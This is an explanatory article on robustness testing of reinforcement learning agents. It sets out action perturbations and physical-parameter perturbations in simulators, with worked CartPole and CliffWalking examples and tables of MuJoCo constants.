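# Action and Parameter Perturbations in Robustness Tests of Reinforcement Learning Agents

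## Simulators, test environments and the sim-to-real gap

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Agents meant for robots or other machines mostly learn in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move. Because no simulator is exact, researchers often test an agent in a deliberately altered copy of the simulator before trusting it elsewhere.

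Two kinds of perturbation are standard in robustness tests. An action perturbation sometimes changes the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. A parameter perturbation changes a physical constant, such as mass, friction or joint stiffness, from its value in training.

### Why agents train in simulators

Reinforcement learning requires many trials. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, write that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk stably, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware. That much practice would wear out the robot's joints, and someone would have to stand by to pick it up after each fall. Other tasks need even more interactions: *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for learning on real robots, notes that PPO, one of the most popular training algorithms,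 can require billions of samples.

Training in the real world can also be dangerous, because an agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, lists autonomous driving, industrial robotics and live financial trading as fields where this is unacceptable. In a simulator, the agent can crash without doing any damage and then try again.

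Simulation is fast as well. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They also point out that simulated experiments are repeatable in a way that experiments on physical robots never quite are, which matters more for testing than for training. According to Bao and colleagues, nearly all researchers working on walking robots now train in simulation first. Some researchers do train on hardware. The *SLAC* method, for example, uses simulation only to find a suitable set of actions and learns the task itself on the robot.

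### The vocabulary, on a cart and a pole

Gymnasium is a widely used open-source collection of simulated tasks. In one of them, *Cart Pole*, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right.

The *state* describes the situation at one instant, here with four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. At each step the agent takes an *action*, here pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and receives a *reward* of +1. An *episode* is one attempt. It starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

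The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. In CartPole, the policy takes four numbers as input and outputs one of two actions, a push to the left or to the right. Training adjusts the network so that its actions lead to more reward.

More exactly, training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in one episode. A perfect CartPole episode has a return of 500. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted version of the sum, in which later rewards weigh less:

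J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over whatever is random, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and the discounted sum for the perfect episode of 500 steps is roughly 99. Test results are normally undiscounted sums.

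The *transition kernel* P(s' | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. CartPole is deterministic after the start, so its kernel puts probability 1 on a single next state, which is determined by the equations of motion and a few constants. The OCaml package *fehu*, which reimplements the task, lists these constants: gravity 9.8, cart mass 1.0, pole mass 0.1, half the pole's length 0.5, push force 10, and a time step of 0.02 seconds. If the cart is at rest with the pole upright and the agent pushes right, one step later the cart is moving right at about 0.20 metres per second and the pole is tipping left at about 0.29 radians per second. Doubling the cart's mass roughly halves both speeds, which changes the kernel but leaves the states, actions and reward the same.

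A kernel can also be random. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the agent crosses a grid of ice that is slippery by default. A move goes in the chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3.

States, actions, kernel, reward and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. On a real robot, the agent usually has only sensor readings that reveal part of the state, so Aljalbout and colleagues use a "partially observable" version of the model.

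### Nominal and test environments, and the gap to reality

The *nominal environment* is the unaltered simulator in which the agent trains. The *test environment* is where the trained policy then has to perform. It could be a physical robot, but in a perturbation test it is an altered copy of the nominal environment. Any difference between the two, such as the doubled cart mass, is a *train-test mismatch*.

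The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference in behaviour or performance of one policy between a simulator and the real system. Usage varies here, and it causes some muddle. Aljalbout and colleagues keep two quantities apart. They use "reality gap" for the difference between the environments themselves, which for the physics they measure by how far the simulator's next-state probabilities lie from the real ones, averaged over the situations that arise in reality. The difference in return they call the "performance gap":

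G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

This second quantity is the sim-to-real gap in performance. Either quantity can be large while the other is small. A simulator can model friction badly without harming a policy that hardly depends on it. But even a small error can ruin a policy that exploits it, and training does produce such policies, because an algorithm that searches for high return will find it in the simulator's errors as readily as in accurately simulated behavior. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that successful transfer does not require an exact simulator, as long as the policy tolerates the differences.

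Some of the differences are constants with the wrong value, such as a poorly measured mass or friction coefficient. Others are effects missing from the simulator. Bao and colleagues give the example of motors, which simulators often treat as perfect sources of torque. Real motors have voltage, current and temperature limits and respond with a delay, so a policy that is stable in simulation can push too hard or at the wrong moment on the robot. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts the discrepancies by the part of the decision process they affect: observation, action, next state or reward. *Physical AI* (2026) includes two further kinds of gap. One arises when the robot meets objects or starting positions that training never covered. The other arises when the simulator counts a result as a success that would fail in reality. For example, it may count a peg as inserted once it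 is deep enough, even if the real part would come loose.

### How the test works

In outline a perturbation test is simple:

1. Train an agent in the nominal environment.
2. Freeze the policy, so that nothing about it changes from here on.
3. Copy the simulator and alter one thing in the copy by a known amount, the *perturbation level*.
4. Run the frozen policy in the copy for many episodes and average the return.
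5. Repeat at other levels, including zero.

The result is a curve of return against perturbation level. Suppose two CartPole agents both score 500 in the nominal environment, but when the cart mass is doubled, one scores 480 and the other 60. The second agent is much less robust to that change, which can't be seen from the nominal scores.

The agent is frozen during the test because, if it kept learning in the altered copy of the simulator, it might recover, and the curve would then measure how quickly it adapts. The copy has only one known alteration, so any fall in return can be attributed to it. A real robot differs from the simulator in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused a fall.

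Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, ran tests of this kind on their own training method. In CartPole they changed the strength of the push and, in a separate test, disturbed the actions. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they changed the stiffness of the leg joint. Hwang and Hong (2023) ran similar tests in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five agents with each algorithm in each environment, then ran every agent 100 times in perturbed copies of that environment.

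### Perturbing the test, the training or the data

Researchers use the word "perturbation" for changes made during training as well as during testing, and they often change the same things in both. A change counts as a robustness test only if it is made to the environment in which the finished policy is evaluated. Changes made during training are meant to produce an agent that will do well in such a test.

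The best-known of these attempts is *domain randomization*, which trains the agent on many versions of the simulator instead of one. The designer sets a range for each constant, and values are drawn at random from these ranges, typically with new values for each episode. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* gives friction, mass, lighting and network latency as examples of what can vary. According to Hwang and Hong, the premise is that if the simulator varies widely enough, the agent will cope with practical conditions without further training. In its plain form, the method aims for a good average return over all the versions, so a policy can have a high average and still fail badly in a few of them.

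*Adversarial training* uses a second agent, rather than chance, to choose disturbances in the simulation, such as pushes to the robot. This agent earns reward when the first agent does badly. The two learn together, so the first gets used to disturbances chosen to make it perform worse.

Researchers can also alter the training data instead of the simulator. They do this mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past steps and never acts during training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe such methods in *RobustRLlib*, a library of 17 robust training algorithms released in October 2026. The methods add artificial steps to the record, rewrite existing ones or give less weight to corrupted ones. Panaganti and colleagues instead used unaltered data that came entirely from the nominal environment. Their algorithm gets its robustness from the way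 it calculates the value of an action, and their agents first encountered a changed push force in the test.

Perturbations used in training are easily confused with those used in testing because the same software can apply both. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides modules that disturb an agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. A researcher can switch on a module during training or only when testing the trained agent. Reports of the two can look much alike, since both may list a level of action noise and the resulting return.

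A robustness test result is hard to interpret without knowing what varied during training, and over what range. If one CartPole agent is trained only with a cart mass of 1.0 and another with masses drawn between 0.5 and 2.5, a test at 2.0 is outside the first agent's experience but within the second's. A good score for the second agent shows that its training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle a change the training designer did not think of.

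### The environments that recur

Studies in this area often use the same few simulated tasks, including CartPole. All are in Gymnasium or its predecessor, OpenAI Gym.

FrozenLake is usually a four-by-four grid with four holes in the ice and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the agent crosses a grid of four rows by twelve columns and loses 1 point per step. If it steps off the cliff along the bottom edge, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route runs beside the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17. The short route is better if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, but when moves sometimes go astray, it is worth losing four more points to stay away from the edge. This trade-off makes the task a popular illustration of robustness.

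The two remaining tasks, Gymnasium's *Hopper* and *Half Cheetah*, run on the MuJoCo physics engine. *Hopper* is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, and the agent sets the torque at three joints to make it hop forward without falling. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional running robot with nine body parts. The agent controls six torques and is rewarded for the distance the robot covers.

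The grid worlds have no masses, springs or other physical parameters to change, so Hwang and Hong tested their grid-world agents only with action perturbations. They used parameter perturbations for tasks with physics.

### Why these two perturbations

In Hwang and Hong's action perturbations, the agent takes a random action with some probability instead of the one given by its policy. They argue that this can happen in practice because the agent's observation may differ from the true state, so that it picks the wrong action, or because noise may affect the action itself. In their parameter perturbations, some simulator settings differ between training and testing, which they say represents well the modelling mismatches between a simulator and the real world.

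These arguments rest on plausibility, because Hwang and Hong ran all their experiments in simulation and had no robot against which to check whether a given perturbation resembled anything that happens to one. Researchers also sometimes use the same perturbation to model different things. Panaganti and colleagues disturbed actions to model noise in the actuators, the motors that carry out a command, and did not mention faulty observations. They changed CartPole's push force to model an outside force acting on the system, although in the simulator that constant is the strength of the agent's own push.

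## Action perturbations: the executed action differs from the chosen one

In an action perturbation, the policy picks an action a, but the simulator executes a different one, ã. In Gu and colleagues' description of a single step, the policy receives an observation and picks a, an "action disruptor" turns a into ã, and the next state follows from the kernel P(s′ | s, ã). The reward also depends on ã. The simulator's physics doesn't change. If a CartPole policy chooses a push to the left and the cart gets a push to the right, the cart responds to that push exactly as it did in training.

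Gu and colleagues attribute the difference between the chosen and executed actions to inaccurate execution and malfunctions. These faults range from a motor with slightly noisy torque to one that has stopped working, and researchers use different formulas for them. The formulas differ in how large the error is and how it changes over time. Some draw a new error at every step, others keep one error for the whole episode, and in a few the error depends on the agent's earlier actions.

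### Random replacement

The random actions in Hwang and Hong's tests are easiest to define when the agent has a short list of possible actions. At each step:

ã = a, with probability 1 − ε
ã = an action drawn at random from the whole list, with probability ε

The draws are independent across steps. This is a fair model of a command corrupted on its way to the machine, or of a slip in a grid world. It does not fit a worn motor well, because wear does not replace commands with random ones.

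The altered environment has a transition kernel of its own, which follows from the nominal one. Suppose there are n actions and the policy has chosen a in state s. With probability 1 − ε the choice stands, and the next state follows P(s′ | s, a). With probability ε the environment draws a replacement, each action b having probability 1/n, and the next state follows P(s′ | s, b). Adding up the cases gives

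P′(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s′ | s, a) + (ε/n) Σ_b P(s′ | s, b)

where the sum runs over all n actions, including a. The second term is ε times the average kernel in that state, and it is the same whichever action the policy chose. So if we compare two actions, a and c, that term cancels:

P′(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, c) = (1 − ε) [ P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, c) ]

Random replacement therefore multiplies the difference between the average effects of any two actions by 1 − ε. At ε = 1, the agent's choices have no effect. In CartPole at ε = 0.2, when the policy chooses to push a resting cart to the right, the cart moves right nine times out of ten and otherwise moves left at the same speed, so its average velocity to the right falls from about 0.20 metres per second to about 0.16.

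In one kind of action perturbation, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with probability ε, drawing the replacement uniformly at random from the legal actions. The draw sometimes lands on the chosen action, so the executed action differs from it less often than ε. Some researchers leave the chosen action out of the draw. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to test agents on Atari games, describes replacement with "another action" from the legal ones, which could mean either. The two conventions give different tests at the same ε. With CartPole's two actions, ε = 0.1 changes 5% of the pushes if the draw includes the chosen action and 10% if it does not. With four actions, the figures are 7.5% and 10%.

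Slippery grid worlds resemble random replacement but follow a different rule. EnvPool's *Toy Text* documentation describes the slippery version of CliffWalking as working like FrozenLake, so an agent that tries to walk right along the cliff moves down with probability 1/3 at each step. No value of ε reproduces this, because random replacement moves the agent down with probability only 1/4 even at ε = 1, where the agent has no control. The slippery version also never moves the agent in the direction opposite to the one it chose.

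### Additive noise and constant offsets

Robots mostly have continuous actions, such as a torque for each joint, and here the usual form is *additive action noise*:

ã = a + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I_d)

This formula adds a separate normally distributed error, with standard deviation σ, to each of the d components of the action. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for actuation errors. The overall size of the error is typically about σ√d, so it grows with the number of components. For the six joints of HalfCheetah, σ = 0.1 gives about 0.24.

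The example code for Robust Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor* departs from the formula by drawing a single random number and adding it to every component of the action. The overall size of the error is the same, but all the joints get the same error in the same direction. This is closer to a disturbance in the controller that commands all the motors than to small imperfections in each motor, which independent errors represent better.

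The effect of the noise also depends on whether it is added before or after *clipping*, which cuts an action back to the permitted range. Chen and colleagues clip first and then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10. Suppose instead that the program clips after adding the noise, the limit is 1, and the policy outputs exactly 1. Clipping would then remove the errors that push the action above the limit but keep those that lower it. The average executed action would be about 0.96, so zero-mean noise would slightly weaken the motor. If the policy output 1.5, the noise would almost never change the executed action.

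A constant offset has the same form as additive noise but keeps one value:

ã = a + b

A constant offset represents a calibration error. Chen and colleagues add 0.05 to every actuator. This offset accumulates faster than independent noise with σ = 0.10, because independent errors partly cancel over time. Over 100 steps, the noise typically adds up to about 1 in either direction, while the offset adds up to 5. A policy that uses feedback to correct its actions may cope with both, but one that relies on precise torques may fail under either.

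Between these two lie errors that drift, for instance as a motor warms up. A simple formula for them is

ξ_t = κ ξ_{t−1} + fresh noise

With κ = 0 the error is drawn independently at every step, and with κ close to 1 it behaves almost like a constant offset. Test software usually varies the error over time in a cruder way. Gu and colleagues let a disruptor act at every step, once per episode or at set intervals, and Chen and colleagues record for each perturbation whether its value changes per step, holds for an episode or stays fixed. A reported σ is hard to interpret without knowing how the error varies over time.

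### Weak, saturated and dead actuators

When a motor loses power, its error is proportional to the command:

ã_i = k_i a_i, with k_i between 0 and 1

Here i numbers the motors. A healthy motor has k = 1, a weak one perhaps k = 0.8, and a dead one k = 0. The factor normally stays the same for a whole episode, since a worn motor does not recover between steps. It can differ between joints, and how the loss is distributed often matters more than its average. For example, a walking robot may be unable to stand if one knee motor is dead, whereas it still moves, though weakly, if every motor has lost 20% of its torque.

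Saturation lowers the maximum torque a motor can produce, so it changes only commands above the new limit. It can ruin the performance of a policy that switches between extreme torques without affecting one that uses only small torques.

Faults can also be intermittent. Google Research's *realworldrl suite*, a set of simulated control tasks, includes dropped actions and stuck actions alongside Gaussian noise. A dropped action never reaches the motor, which is equivalent to k = 0 for that moment. A stuck action stays at one value for a while regardless of the policy's output, so the error grows as the policy adjusts to correct it.

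Power loss can be classed as either an action perturbation or a parameter perturbation. In MuJoCo, a constant called the *gear* converts a command into a torque, so multiplying the gear by 0.8 has the same effect on the motion as multiplying the command by 0.8. Chen and colleagues scale the gear and classify this as a change to the physics rather than the action. CartPole's push force is a similar case.

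### Repeated and delayed actions

Some faults leave the action intact but get its timing wrong. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced *sticky actions* for Atari 2600 games. At each step there is a probability ς that the game executes the previous action again instead of the new one:

ã_t = a_t, with probability 1 − ς
ã_t = ã_{t−1}, with probability ς

The paper recommends ς = 0.25, so a new action takes effect immediately three times out of four. The probability that the old action repeats exactly k times first is ς^k (1 − ς), which gives an average delay of a third of a step. A sluggish mechanism or an unreliable connection might produce similar delays.

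Unlike random noise, the errors caused by sticky actions depend on the agent's own past. Repeating the previous action causes an error only when the policy has chosen a different one. Sticky actions were designed this way because most Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. The aim was to expose such agents while leaving the games about as hard for others, and the paper's results at ς = 0.25 fit that aim. In the game Asterix, the score of the Brute, a crude method that depends on determinism, fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of DQN, a standard deep-learning agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Both agents were trained as well as tested with sticky actions, so these scores show which methods can learn under the perturbation, not how a policy trained without it would cope.

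A fixed *delay* of δ steps has a simpler formula:

ã_t = a_{t−δ}

A delay fits the definition of an action perturbation because the action executed at a given moment differs from the one the policy chose at that moment. In one test, Chen and colleagues delay actions by a single control step of 8 milliseconds. In another, they draw a delay of zero or one step for each episode. There is no earlier action to execute at the start of an episode, so they repeat the first one until the delay has passed. They also vary how long the simulator holds each command before the policy issues the next. They list all of this as "latency", separate from changes to the action.

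*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* uses the game Q\*bert to show that random delays and sticky actions have different effects. The player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off. If an agent about to land on the edge switches to doing nothing, the old jump will probably stop in time under sticky actions, but under a random delay it continues until the delay has run out.

Timing errors also break the Markov property. After random replacement or additive noise, the next state still depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the altered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. With sticky actions, the next state also depends on the previous executed action, and with a delay of δ steps, it depends on the last δ chosen actions. Adding those actions to the state restores the Markov property, but a policy trained in the nominal environment normally does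 not receive them as input, so it lacks information it needs to act well in the test.

### The reward changes too

In many tasks the reward depends on the action, and then an action perturbation changes the reward directly as well as through the motion. For random replacement the expected reward follows the same formula as the kernel:

r′(s, a) = (1 − ε) r(s, a) + (ε/n) Σ_b r(s, b)

Whether the reward is calculated from the chosen or the executed action doesn't matter in CartPole, where every step earns +1 whatever the action. It often matters in simulated robots, because their reward functions subtract a *control cost* for large torques. The Robust Gymnasium code calculates this cost from the executed action, which includes the noise. If the cost is c times the sum of the squared torques, adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ to each of d motors raises it on average by c·d·σ²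 per step. With c = 0.1, six motors and σ = 0.1, the policy loses 6 points of reward over 1,000 steps even if the noise doesn't change the robot's movement.

A weak motor has the opposite effect. At k = 0.8 the control cost falls to 64% of its original value, so a robot that moves slightly worse can get a higher return. It therefore helps to record the distance covered and the control cost separately, as the Robust Gymnasium code does.

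### Worked example: the edge of the cliff

CliffWalking is small enough that we can calculate the effect of random action replacement. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are cliff. The 13-step route goes up one cell, right eleven and down one, so it passes directly above all ten cliff cells.

In each of those ten cells the policy chooses "right". With probability ε the environment draws one of the four directions instead, and a quarter of these draws are "down". So the chance of falling is ε/4 per cell, and the chance of falling somewhere on a first pass is

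f = 1 − (1 − ε/4)^10

This is about 22% at ε = 0.1 and about 65% at ε = 0.4. The formula leaves out the start cell, where a random step to the right also leads into the cliff, and detours after harmless slips.

Each fall lowers the return by about 106 points, 100 for the penalty and about six for the steps the agent has already taken. The agent falls f/(1 − f) times on average before it gets across. At ε = 0.1 that is 0.29 falls, so the expected return is about −13 − 0.29 × 106, or −44.

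An agent on the 17-step route along the top row falls only if it slips down three rows before it can climb back, which is very unlikely at ε = 0.1. On the 15-step middle route, a fall takes two slips. The table gives rough expected returns for all three routes, assuming that an agent on the middle or top route heads back to its row after slipping down.

| ε | Edge of the cliff (13 steps) | Middle row (15 steps) | Top row (17 steps) |
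|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | −15 | −17 |
| 0.01 | −16 | −15 | −17 |
| 0.1 | −44 | −16 | −17 |
| 0.4 | −210 | −29 | −19 |

As ε grows, the best route moves away from the edge one row at a time. The edge route is better than the middle one only while ε is below about 0.007, and better than the top one only while ε is below about 0.015. In the nominal environment the edge route is the best by two points, so an agent trained there has good reason to choose it, but at ε = 0.1 that choice loses nearly thirty points.

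Including the omitted effects would lower all these returns without changing their order. At ε = 0.4, falls from the start cell alone lower every route's return by about 14 points. Sideways slips also slow the agent, because random moves cancel out on average and it advances only 1 − ε of a cell per step. At ε = 0.4 it needs about 1.7 times as many steps to cross, and on the edge route each extra step is another chance to fall.

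The form of the perturbation can matter more than its level. Suppose an agent follows the edge route with sticky actions at ς = 0.25 and keeps going right in whatever row it finds itself. Above the cliff, a repeated action is just another step to the right. Repeats change something only at the two turns, where they move the agent one row higher after the first move up or push it into the wall in the last column. Neither causes a fall, and the expected return is about −14. Random replacement at ε = 0.25 lowers the same route's expected return to about −110. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* objects to uniform random actions for a similar reason: they can interfere badly with a policy that has to pass along a narrow cliff.

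### Exploration noise

During training, most agents sometimes act at random to discover better actions. Under a common rule, *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one it currently rates highest. Random replacement follows the same formula, so a trained policy gets the same average return with ε-greedy exploration in the nominal simulator as it does without exploration in a copy with random replacement.

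Exploration is part of how the agent gathers experience, not a train-test mismatch. The tester normally switches it off before measuring the nominal return. If the tester forgets, the score at "zero perturbation" already includes some action noise.

Whether exploration in training prepares an agent for random actions in the test depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action as if the agent will make the best choice at every later step. It therefore ignores its own future exploration and settles on the edge route, however often the agent fell during training. Hwang and Hong's Q-learning agent took that route. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Falls caused by exploration then lower its estimates for the cells beside the cliff, and with enough exploration it learns to keep its distance.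 But if exploration fades to zero by the end of training, Sarsa will also come to prefer the edge.

### Wrong observations

Hwang and Hong cite faulty observations as a reason for testing with random actions. By the definition used here, faulty observations are not action perturbations, because the machine still executes the wrong action the policy chose. Gu and colleagues likewise use a separate "observation disruptor", which acts before the policy chooses.

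The difference matters in practice because action errors that begin in the sensors are not spread evenly across states. Suppose a sensor in CliffWalking sometimes places the agent one column too far to the right. In the first nine cells above the cliff, this is harmless because the policy would go right from either column. In the tenth, the agent appears to be above the goal, so the policy chooses "down" and the agent walks off the cliff. If the sensor errs 10% of the time, a first pass along the edge fails 10% of the time, always in that cell. With random action replacement at ε = 0.1, it fails 22% of the time, and the failure can happen in any of the ten cells.

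For policies that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, Zhang and colleagues derive upper limits on how much return a policy can lose to observation noise and to action noise. The limit for observation noise contains the term λε_s, where ε_s is the largest observation error and λ measures how sharply the policy's output reacts to its input. The limit for action noise instead contains σ√d, which does not depend on the policy. Training a smoother policy can reduce λ, but it doesn't change the noise in the motors. These worst-case limits are a poor guide to the loss in a particular test, but they show why one faulty sensor can cause very different action errors in two policies. A test with uniform random actions gives both policies the same error rate in every state, so it can miss the one that is fragile to sensor faults.

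### Adversaries

An adversary that picks the worst available action also fits the definition, but the error is no longer random. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let an adversary replace the agent's action with a fixed probability at each step. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same set-up. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary acts at every step but can change each component of the action only by a limited amount.

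The perturbation levels of random and adversarial tests are not comparable. Above the cliff the worst action is always "down", so an adversary that takes over in 10% of steps causes a fall with probability 0.1 per cell, compared with 0.025 for random replacement at the same rate. With the adversary, the agent falls on its first pass along the cliff about 65% of the time, as often as with random replacement at ε = 0.4.

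## Parameter perturbations: the physics differs from the simulator's

In a parameter perturbation, the simulator executes the policy's action exactly as chosen, but the machine responds differently than it did in training. To define this, we can treat a simulator as a whole family of transition kernels:

{ P_θ(s′ | s, a) : θ in Θ }

θ is the list of the simulator's physical constants, and Θ is the set of values they can take. Each θ defines a Markov decision process with the same states, actions and reward function. The agent trains at the nominal values θ₀, and the tester runs the frozen policy at θ₀ + Δ. If the cart mass goes from 1.0 to 2.0 and nothing else changes, Δ is 1.0 in the entry for cart mass and zero elsewhere.

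Chen and colleagues define a shift in the dynamics as a change in how the environment responds to the same state and executed action. The family P_θ includes only changes that can be made by altering a constant in the simulator. For example, CartPole's track is frictionless, and if the code has no friction constant, no value of Δ can add friction.

### One step of CartPole

The effect of a constant depends on where it enters the equations of motion. Let φ be the pole's angle from the vertical, ω its angular velocity, F the push, g gravity, m the pole's mass, M the mass of cart and pole together, and L half the pole's length. TigerControl, a library of control problems, calculates the accelerations as follows:

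B = (F + m L ω² sin φ) / M

α = (g sin φ − B cos φ) / [ L (4/3 − m cos² φ / M) ]

a = B − m L α cos φ / M

B is an intermediate result, α is the pole's angular acceleration, and a is the cart's acceleration. The program multiplies both accelerations by the time step, 0.02 seconds, and adds the results to the velocities. It updates the positions of the cart and pole using the old velocities, so a push changes the velocities one step before it changes the positions.

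The table gives the velocities after one push to the right, starting from rest. In the last column, the pole starts out leaning 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right, so a push to the right is correct.

| Constants | Cart speed, upright start (m/s) | Leftward tipping speed, upright start (rad/s) | Leftward tipping speed, leaning start (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.195 | 0.293 | 0.260 |
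| Pole twice as long (L = 1.0) | 0.195 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| Half the push (F = 5) | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.114 |
| Cart twice as heavy | 0.099 | 0.148 | 0.117 |
| Pole five times as heavy | 0.178 | 0.267 | 0.225 |

Changing two physical constants by the same percentage can have very different effects on the motion. Doubling the pole's length halves the speed at which it turns but leaves the cart's speed unchanged. Halving the push halves both speeds when the pole starts upright. When the pole is leaning, the weaker push loses more than half of its righting effect, because gravity still pulls the pole over as strongly as before. Doubling the cart's mass has almost the same effect as halving the push. Even a fivefold increase in the pole's mass changes both speeds by only 9% when the pole starts upright.

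The tester also has to update any quantities the program derives from the constants. In the version of CartPole published by Google (2020), the program calculates the total mass M and the product mL once, during set-up. TigerControl's equations use the total mass but never the cart's mass on its own. If a tester doubles the cart's mass after set-up without updating M, the environment is still the nominal one, so any policy will look perfectly robust. If the tester doubles L but not mL, the cart's speed in the table is 0.188 instead of 0.195, an error that nobody would notice from the return.

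Simulated robots have the same problem. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, a body's mass is separate from its inertia, which determines how hard it is to rotate. Doubling only the mass in a loaded model makes a limb twice as heavy but no harder to turn about its own centre of mass.

### The constants usually shifted

The first four rows of the next table mostly follow the list that Panaganti and colleagues give for Hopper and HalfCheetah. Their list omits HalfCheetah's friction loss, so the table gives MuJoCo's default. The gravity value comes from *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) and the torso masses from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Three numbers for a leg are for the thigh, shin and foot joints, in that order.

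| Constant | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Joint stiffness | 0 at all three joints | back leg 240, 180, 120; front leg 180, 120, 60 |
| Joint damping | 1 | back leg 6.0, 4.5, 3.0; front leg 4.5, 3.0, 1.5 |
| Joint friction loss | 0 | 0 |
| Actuator range | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Gravity | 9.81, downwards | 9.81, downwards |
| Torso mass | 3.53 | 6.36 |

*Stiffness* acts as a spring in the joint, producing a torque of −k·x, where k is the stiffness and x is the joint's displacement from its rest angle. When HalfCheetah's back thigh is 0.5 radians from rest, the spring pulls it back with a torque of 120. Hopper is trained without springs, so a positive stiffness adds them. On a real machine, a rubber element that softens with age would lower the stiffness, and a cable or hose running across a joint would raise it.

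*Damping* resists motion in proportion to speed, with a torque of −d·v. At 10 radians per second, the same thigh meets a resisting torque of 60. Grease thickens in the cold and increases damping, so a robot may move more stiffly just after it starts up.

*Friction loss* is dry friction in a joint. It hardly depends on speed, and a joint at rest does not move until the torque exceeds it. Tight seals and worn gears can cause it. It is a different constant from the friction between foot and ground, which *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* varies because simulators often model it poorly. Hopper needs ground friction to push itself forward, so a slippery floor can make it fall even if its joints work perfectly.

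The *actuator range* is the range of commands a motor accepts. Narrowing it could represent a weak battery or a motor that limits its output when it gets hot.

Changing the *mass* represents a payload or an inaccurate estimate of the robot's mass. Increasing gravity also makes the robot heavier, but it doesn't resemble carrying a load. If every part doubles in mass, the motors accelerate the body half as much, while a falling body still falls at the usual rate. Doubling gravity instead makes the body fall twice as fast, without changing how much the motors accelerate it.

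Gravity varies by about half a percent over the Earth's surface, so no robot on Earth will encounter the 50% to 200% range in *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*. Gravity is probably popular in these tests partly because it is easy to change, as a single number that affects the whole body. The same paper also tilts the platform of a simulated arm by 45 degrees, which changes the direction of gravity relative to the machine. This happens to real robots whenever they stand on a slope.

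### Absolute and percentage shifts

A tester can state a shift as a new value or as a percentage of the nominal one. Percentages allow rough comparisons between constants with different units. They also suit constants with several values, such as HalfCheetah's six joint stiffnesses. Raising all six by 50% preserves their ratios, whereas adding 60 to each would double the front foot's stiffness and raise the back thigh's by only a quarter.

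A percentage change has no effect on a parameter whose nominal value is zero, such as Hopper's joint stiffness. Panaganti and colleagues therefore use absolute values for Hopper's foot stiffness, up to at least 15, but percentages for its damping. Chen and colleagues' software has a separate operation for parameters that are nominally zero, which assigns a value instead of multiplying the old one.

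Percentage changes are also asymmetric. A constant can rise by 200% but cannot fall by more than 100%, and the opposite of doubling is halving, which is a fall of only 50%. Chen and colleagues offer a method for drawing random multipliers that weights a factor and its reciprocal equally. However, their fixed test levels run in equal steps from 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal value, so the lowest level is a larger change in ratio than the highest.

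### One constant or several at once

Most tests change a single constant, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* varies mass and friction separately and then jointly. Trying ten values for each of three constants takes 30 tests if the constants are varied one at a time, but 1,000 if every combination is tested. Testers who vary several constants together therefore often draw the values at random.

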